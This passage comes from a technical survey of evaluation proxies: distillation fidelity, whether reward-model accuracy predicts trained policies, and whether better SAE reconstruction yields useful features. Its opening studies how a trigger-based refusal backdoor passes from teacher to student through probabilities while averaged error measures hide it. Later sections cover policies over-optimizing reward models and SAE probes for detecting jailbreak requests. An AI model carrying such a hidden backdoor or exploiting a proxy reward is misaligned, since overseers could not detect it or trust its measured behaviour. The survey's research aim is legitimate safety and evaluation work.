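Students learned the test knowledge about as well from sampled text as from the teacher's probabilities. They picked up the backdoor almost only from probabilities, although the teachers refused at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. A student trained on sampled Dolly answers would appear to have no backdoor because its teacher almost never refused those questions. The probabilities could still contain traces of the backdoor, such as a slightly higher chance of refusal when a question happened to contain "many".

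The evidence for the backdoor is stronger than the evidence for test knowledge. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They trained one student, Qwen3-0.6B, on outputs from a teacher that had not seen the test questions. With sampled numbers, that student scored only 1.5 points (three questions) lower on GPQA than the student of the test-trained teacher. On ARC-Challenge the gap was 8.9 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

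Averaging error over common inputs hides a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as it hides an error on a rare but decisive token. Two students can match a teacher equally well on every prompt without the trigger, even if only one of them has the backdoor.

### Missing inputs or the wrong space

All these failures might come from the choice of inputs rather than the space in which developers measured error. If a student matched its teacher's probabilities exactly on every input, including harmful requests and triggers, it would behave identically to the teacher. The KL curves in the digit experiment looked the same because Kitkana and Arora computed them on noise images and the three extra outputs. The divergence would have differed between the two students if they had computed it on real digits and the digit outputs.

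The lost refusals partly fit this reading. Budathoki and colleagues trained on no harmful requests, and changing only the input format raised Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 19.2% to 51.4% under the same loss. König and colleagues' control students also trained only on harmless prompts, but their compliance with harmful requests was just one or two percentage points higher than their teachers'. These students learned from answers written by an unaltered copy of themselves, while Budathoki's learned partly from Dolly's reference answers, so the content of the target may matter as well as the inputs. Budathoki and colleagues deliberately added no safety examples, so their experiment can't show whether including harmful requests would have preserved the refusals.

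In the backdoor experiment, the rate of triggered refusals depended on both the inputs and the type of training. Training on the teacher's probabilities produced a rate of 57.5% with Dolly inputs and 5.0% with numbers, while training on sampled text with Dolly inputs produced 1.1%. The rate also depended on the trigger: in Gemma-4B, the trigger made of common words produced refusals 85.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% to 46.0% for three rarer triggers.

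Sampled text and probabilities both measure error in output space, though sampled text is much noisier, so this is still not a comparison between spaces. Sampling many replies to each prompt might reveal what a single reply does not, but Mansurov and colleagues did not test this.

Training a student on a wider range of inputs would not prevent it from inheriting a bad trait from its teacher. If Tang and Yen had added scenarios about risk to their training questions, students of the harm-accepting teacher would have learned its choices more directly. Such scenarios can help find the trait, but removing it requires a different teacher or further training toward a different target. In their experiments, further training on preferences raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less than students of the unaltered one.

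Accuracy and agreement ranked students differently on the same test. On the spoken words, the most accurate students of the fake teacher disagreed with the real teacher on 12.5% of recordings, while the real teacher's own students were slightly less accurate but disagreed on 11.4%. Missing inputs cannot explain this difference either, because accuracy and agreement were measured on the same recordings. Which students are better depends on whether a developer wants correct answers or a faithful copy of the real teacher.

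## Whether reward model scores predict the policies trained on them

Developers can test a distilled student on its own answers, but to properly test a reward model, they need to evaluate a policy optimized against it. This takes a full training run for every candidate reward model, so developers usually rely on accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model gives the better answer the top score.

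### Ranking accuracy and how researchers check it

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when each prompt has two answers. Most prompts in RewardBench 2, the benchmark from Malik and colleagues, have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.

To test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of policies optimized against it, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models and then optimize the same starting policy against each. They use best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, often with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. They then grade the resulting policies by an independent standard and correlate the grades with the accuracies. A Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings, and is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. A Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

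The sample size here is the number of reward models, however many test questions each one answers. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.5 with 17 reward models and 0.89 with six.

People cannot grade millions of answers, so researchers often treat a second reward model's scores as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (posted in 2022, published in 2023). As the policy moved further from its starting point, its score under the proxy, the reward model it was optimized against, kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. They called this over-optimization.

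Newer models can also score higher on a reward model while doing worse on another test. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B against a Skywork reward model. The policy's reward score rose from 51 to 70 between steps 150 and 450, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse than the one at step 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers. A comparison of reward models therefore depends partly on when each training run stops.

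### Ten reward models as truth and as proxy

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 truth-proxy pairs. They optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either by choosing the best of 1,280 answers or by PPO without a KL penalty.

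Their measure of success, the normalized drop ratio, stands in for regret. It is the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy divided by the gain from optimizing the true reward itself. Suppose the starting policy has a true reward of 2, and optimizing the true reward raises it to 4 while optimizing the proxy raises it to 3.5. The ratio is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. It is negative if optimizing the proxy made the policy worse, and it can exceed one because training on the true reward does not necessarily find the best policy.

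Across the pairs, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still have quite different ratios. A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.48 without a penalty. But the main experiment also used no penalty and gave 0.61, so some of that difference may be noise.

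Accuracy would settle the matter if the score were simply the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error. Wen and colleagues solve this case numerically, but it also has a short formula. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs of answers, each point of score gained by selecting high-scoring answers brings

$$\cos^2(180^\circ \times a)$$

points of true reward. At an accuracy of 65% that is 0.21 points, at 75% it is 0.5, and at 90% it is 0.90. Under this model more optimization never lowers the true reward. Many of the real pairs departed from the expected curve. With one reward model as the truth, optimizing against the proxies caused almost no decline in true reward. With another as the truth, nearly every proxy eventually caused a noticeable decline, although the accuracies were similar.

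The choice of test answers also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. The quality of the answers mattered more than sampling them from the policy's own starting model, which did not consistently help. The most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, into a range where only distinctions among good answers still matter.

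Testing more answers per prompt helped a little. Using five answers instead of two, which gives ten comparisons per prompt instead of one, raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between randomly drawn test sets. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to each prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators had to make, the advantage for best-of-n shrank quickly as answers were added, and PPO showed no significant advantage.

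The ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on, which favours accuracy as a predictor. In another best-of-n test by Wen and colleagues, the correlation was much lower among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

### A plateau for reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues compared a more varied collection of reward models. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's average result on these tests and its RewardBench 2 score was 0.87.

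For PPO, they trained the same model against 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the same preference data without a reward model.

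The plateau may look flatter than it is because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across a range of training settings. Choosing the best checkpoint is a sensible way to use a reward model, but it hides over-optimization, since a policy that peaks and then collapses counts the same as one that reaches the same peak and stays there.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced policies that performed well below the plateau. Some of these reward models were built from a different starting model than the policy, such as a Llama Instruct reward model paired with a Tulu policy, and they often failed to improve the policy at all. Others had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy trained on, a mismatch that the coverage bound also penalizes. Changing the KL penalty did not fix the problem for reward models from a different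 starting model. The best-of-n results still tracked the benchmark, so these reward models could pick out good answers even though PPO made little use of them.

### Newer benchmarks and their sample sizes

Several newer benchmarks come with their own checks against trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CARB, which tests knowledge of ten cultures. *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user.

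| Benchmark | Optimization | Reward models | Relation to policy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | 113 | Pearson 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | Plateau from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| CARB | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 17 | $r^2$ above 0.6 |
| PRMB | Best-of-n | about 9 | Spearman 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-n | 6 | Spearman 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | Spearman 0.37 |

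CARB has the best evidence on policies trained with reinforcement learning. Reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained policies handled cultural questions, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a machine translation of the first RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%. A benchmark seems to predict policies much better when its questions resemble the task. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with best-of-n, where accuracy on mathematics predicted results on mathematics (0.61) much better than accuracy on any other subject did (at most 0.34). They did not find this pattern with PPO.

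The studies with fewer reward models provide much weaker evidence. *PRMB* doesn't report how many reward models its correlation covers, but the coefficient and p-value are consistent with nine. With nine models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can be enough to produce the difference between that coefficient and the 0.63 that RewardBench 2 reached on the same task. Ma and colleagues used six reward models, and neither of their correlations is distinguishable from zero, though they describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of policies. They reply that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs of answers. This makes the accuracies precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the correlations.

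*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compares two reward models used to train an agent that searches for information. Training with the more accurate one raised the share of the agent's attempts that earned one of the top three of seven grades from 19.1% to 40.2%. With the less accurate one, the final share was about ten percentage points lower. The more accurate reward model produced the better agent, as expected, but with only two reward models, chance alone would give that order half the time.

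### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained Qwen3-8B separately against two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The reward models scored almost the same on three standard benchmarks, with 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% for RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

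Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasons reward models write for their choices. A reward model may correctly prefer one reply to an upset user because that reply has bullet points, when the real difference is that the other reply is insensitive. They counted how often a correct choice came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. On one benchmark this happened in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, and the gap between the models was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. A policy can learn to add bullet points to every reply, and a reward model that relies on them will then overrate replies unlike any in the test.

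This account is plausible, but two reward models are too few to establish it. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Qwen3-14B is also from the same family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a shared starting model can matter a lot.

Best-of-n can miss such differences too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models gave similar results when they selected among finished answers. But when each was used to train a policy with PPO, the policy's true reward soon declined for two of the three.

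### Accurate but too even

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these gaps determine how fast a policy can learn. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. When it is low, the policy's usual answers score about the same, and the gradient used to improve the policy nearly vanishes. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

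Take a policy with three possible answers to a prompt and two reward models to train it on:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | just under 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | just under 50% | 0 | 0.99 | −1 |
| C | one in a million | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 67%. Both models' scores run from −1 to 1. But the policy almost never gives answer C, so it learns almost entirely from the difference between the scores for A and B. Model 1 gives a difference of 0.01, while model 2 gives a difference of 2.

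In the simplest version of policy gradient training, each answer has its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Raising A's probability from 50% to 90% then takes about 200 times as long with the perfectly accurate model. The delay grows without limit as the gap between A and B shrinks. Some training methods, including GRPO, divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, which would remove most of the delay in this example.

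Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, even if that candidate scores only 0.01 higher than the next. This is one reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth ranked answers as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on the same scale.

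| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

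After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure for the policy's own answers is largely due to the artificial sixth model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two matters. The low correlation for UltraFeedback answers is a bigger concern in practice, because public benchmarks also use answers from other models.

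Training directly on the true reward provides separate evidence that variance matters. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, so a normalized drop ratio measured then would have been above one. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

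Variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gain in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for this to become the largest gain in true reward. This dependence on the policy may help explain why Malik and colleagues' reward models failed on policies from a different starting model, though that experiment did not measure variance.

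### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies reward errors by their effect on training.

In the familiar kind of harmful error, the reward model scores a bad answer above the best one, and the policy learns to give the bad answer. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if the policy already gives it often, because training may stall at that answer.

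Two kinds of error usually do little harm. The first is a wrong score below the policy's current average, because training moves probability away from such answers anyway. The exception is when the underrated answer was the best one available. The second is an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives, which has little influence at least for a while. The proof of this second result requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that long optimization can lead the policy to rare, overrated answers.

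The same rule for how logits change implies that some errors are beneficial, which is less intuitive. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 20%, and each of 79 bad answers has −1 and 1%. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer exceeds it by 1.62, so its logit grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$. The mediocre answer's logit grows at $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, more than 17 times as fast. The mediocre answer gains probability so quickly that the best answer at first becomes less likely.

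Now let the reward model wrongly give the mediocre answer −1. The mean squared error over the policy's answers is $0.20 \times 1.8^2 = 0.65$, which is large on this scale. But only the best answer now scores above average, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough initially. They assume exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one, so the error may not help.

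The effect also appeared in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which Shang and colleagues trained to follow two instructions at once. One instruction, for example, was to start the reply with a verb. When they gave half the reward for each instruction followed, and one instruction was much easier than the other, the policy could end up learning only the easy one. Rewarding only replies that followed both instructions could teach it both. In other cases, partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so withholding partial credit is not always better.

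### How well harm-aware accuracy works

Shang and colleagues turned this classification into a new metric. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average. For a better answer $y^+$ and worse answers $y^-_k$, the reward model $r$ passes if

$$\max_k r(y^-_k) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\, \bar V\,\}$$

where $\bar V$ is an estimate of the average score of the policy's answers to the same prompt. If the policy averages 5 and the reward model gives the better answer 2 and the worse one 3, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will discourage both answers. Computing it requires sampling some answers from the policy, which costs little compared with training.

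To test the metric, they trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to give a gain closer to the best of the 13 than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. But every Spearman correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even 0.4 would not be statistically significant. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely produces did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on such answers are not the main reason accuracy predicts the gain so poorly here.

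These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The most likely reason is that the two studies chose their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues changed the share of wrong labels and kept nearly everything else fixed, so their reward models differed in little besides accuracy. Shang and colleagues used public reward models with different starting models and training data, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

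### Accuracy as a first filter

The evidence that accuracy predicts policy performance is strongest for best-of-n, where only the order of scores matters and more than a hundred reward models have been tested. The correlation there is 0.87, but those models range from poor to excellent. If the range of accuracy on a developer's shortlist were only a third as wide, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.5.

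For reinforcement learning, accuracy can be used to reject a bad reward model but is a poor guide to choosing among good ones. Measuring it is still useful because scoring the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2 requires no training run. The risk is setting the cut-off too high. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a cut-off of 65 would have excluded reward models that trained equally good policies, while keeping high-scoring ones that did not suit the policy.

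Before training a policy, a developer can measure the reward variance by sampling answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. Building both models from the same starting model and training them on similar prompts avoids the failures that Malik and colleagues observed. They advise developers to use a top-ranked reward model's training recipe on their own starting model rather than download the finished model. Developers can also test the reward model on labelled answers to their own training prompts. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training prompts predicted the trained policies' performance markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

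None of these checks can detect over-optimization, because it depends on answers that the policy has not yet learned to give. Detecting it requires at least a trial training run with the shortlisted reward models, with several checkpoints graded by something other than the reward model used for training.

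## Whether better reconstructions make sparse autoencoders more useful

Developers use reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much as they use accuracy for reward models. Both measures take little compute, and developers hope that a better score means a better tool. Researchers use SAEs to find concepts in a model's activations, to change its behaviour by editing features, and to detect harmful requests, so they can test whether better reconstruction helps with each use.

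### The measures in SAEBench

Most comparisons of SAEs look at the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, meaning how well an SAE reconstructs activations with a given average number of active features per token ($L_0$). Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether SAEs that do well on this trade-off also do well on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures.

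| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a feature for a general concept stays silent on cases that a more specific feature covers |
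| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about a thing and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a biased classifier from using the wrong cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's features harms the classifier for that class only |

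In RAVEL, for example, a researcher copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With a good SAE, the model's output then puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The design with the best trade-off did not do best on the task measures. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. Matryoshka training requires nested subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own, which makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Yet with 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst and also came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

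Absorption shows how a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity can make features worse. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for pigs and mammals needs both to be active on the word "pig". It can instead build the mammal direction into the pig feature and keep the mammal feature off for pigs. Training favours this because the reconstruction is just as good with fewer active features, but anyone who uses the mammal feature to detect mammals will miss the pigs. When Karvonen and colleagues made the SAEs wider, loss recovered generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

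### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on recognizing harmful intent, a task with direct safety uses. They trained classifiers on the layer 20 activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 requests. They then tested the classifiers on 1,014 similar requests and on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from other sources and used different jailbreaks.

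A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the similar requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected probes restricted to a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because such probes have less room to fit accidental patterns. But the best single feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on similar requests and clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

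Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, objected that this does not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe on a few features might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

Another comparison in the same post avoids the objection. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which a perfect SAE would make identical to the original activation. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar requests, the probe went from misranking about one pair in 1,000 to about one in 20. A developer who checked only familiar requests would have concluded that the reconstruction kept everything needed to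 detect harm.

SAEs fine-tuned on chat data still reduced the probe's performance on unfamiliar requests by 0.039. Adding the probe's own training requests to the fine-tuning data did not significantly change this performance. A lack of relevant training text therefore probably explains only part of the loss, and squared error may be the wrong measure here.

The experiment shows that reconstructions lose useful information, but it did not compare many SAEs whose reconstructions differed in quality. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* addresses that comparison more directly. It notes that newer designs reconstruct better at a fixed sparsity, but warns that reconstruction loss may still be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

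SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. One clear feature is enough to find such a flaw, even if the SAE reconstructs everything else badly.

### Predicting the effect of combined interventions

Researchers who edit several features at once often know what each one does alone and assume that the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well this assumption holds. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed different subsets of them from the activation. For each set $S$ of features that remained, they recorded a response $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct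 verb form minus that of the wrong one. They fitted an additive model $a(S)$, with one constant and one effect per feature, to 256 random subsets and tested it on 128 others.

Their SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in the response that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\left[(g(S)-a(S))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]}$$

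Suppose two features carry the same information, so that keeping either one raises the response from 0 to 2 and keeping both raises it no further. The best additive model predicts 0.5 with neither feature, 1.5 with one and 2.5 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Dividing that by the variance of the response, 0.75, gives an SAR of one third.

Selection regret measures what a researcher loses by trusting the additive model. If $S^*$ is the test subset with the highest actual response and $\hat S$ the one with the highest predicted response, the regret is

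$$\frac{g(S^*) - g(\hat S)}{\max_S g(S) - \min_S g(S)}$$

It is zero if the model picks the best subset and one if it picks the worst.

Ma, Mei and Sala compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B. The table gives Spearman correlations with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and with SAR, over 1,800 measurements per behaviour. A sign error means wrongly predicting whether removing features raises or lowers the response.

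| Behaviour | FVU and regret | SAR and regret | FVU and sign errors | SAR and sign errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.011 | 0.220 | −0.080 | 0.269 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.005 | 0.235 | −0.114 | 0.430 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.028 | 0.199 | −0.013 | 0.396 |

The near-zero correlations for FVU are weaker evidence against reconstruction than they look. The researchers left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so keeping all 16 features always gave exactly the original activation, however poor the SAE. This rules out the most direct way a bad reconstruction could lead to a bad choice. SAR also has a built-in advantage, because it and regret both measure failures of the same additive model. Even with that advantage, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the rankings. The figures also pool many prompts from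 only six SAEs, so they mix differences between prompts with differences between SAEs.

A control experiment in three larger models gives cleaner evidence. Ma, Mei and Sala replaced the 16 feature contributions on each prompt with random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same space, so the reconstruction was identical. The SAE's own features still had a lower median SAR than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the SAE's features and 0.120 for the mixtures. Two sets of features can therefore reconstruct an activation equally well but differ in how predictably their effects combine.

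Additive predictions were also much worse for steering a model by adding feature directions, a common practical use. With 16 published directions in Llama-3.1 8B, additive predictions left 64% of the variation in exam accuracy unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%.

### Scores that a random model can match

An SAE can also score highly without capturing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of every token.

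The interpretability scores came from having a language model describe a feature and then judge from the description whether marked tokens in a text would activate it. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two. The gap in interpretability between trained and randomized models was wider in the smaller models.

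The randomized models' features mostly responded to one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find such features even though the model has learned nothing. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and a measure of this spread did distinguish trained from random models. The SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, since there was little else to find. But their scores mean that good reconstruction and easily described features are not enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned in training.

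Averaging across features can inflate the interpretability score further. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE that would have an excellent average score because most of its features each detect one pair of adjacent words, even though a few uninterpretable features do nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### Agreement between training runs

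If two SAEs trained on the same model find different features, a researcher has little reason to treat either set as the model's own concepts. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reconstruction can appear to have settled while the similarity between features from different random seeds is still within 1.5% of the similarity between random directions. The training runs were short, and longer training made the features more similar.

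In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data. They paired each feature of an SAE trained on less data with one from an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although loss recovered was already close to its final value.

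Weaker matches could pair unrelated features. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code. The agreement may also be higher than it would be between fully independent runs. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both SAEs, which is hard to explain unless both runs started from the same random weights.

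Loss recovered also understates the benefit of more data. In one series of ReLU SAEs, it was 99.3% at 5 million tokens and 99.5% at 500 million, but the unrecovered loss was about 1.4 times as large at 5 million tokens.

Even if many features fail to reappear in another run, they may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, the unstable features span much the same subspace in every run, but each SAE splits it into different features. Researchers can therefore have more confidence in the group than in any one of its features.

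Better reconstruction and better features can also occur together. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose true features are known, because only eight neurons in each layer's MLP are active at a time. At one layer, a transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of 0.010, against 0.038 for an SAE. The transcoder's features were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47. However, the transcoder takes the MLP's input and has the same structure as the MLP, which could explain both advantages.

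### How reliable the benchmarks are

A poor measure of usefulness could also explain a weak link between reconstruction and usefulness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited its main task measures. He scored one SAE five times on each measure with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

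| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and built another SAE with exactly the correct features. With ten features deleted, SCR ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones, and TPP scores did not correlate with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs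 could represent. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

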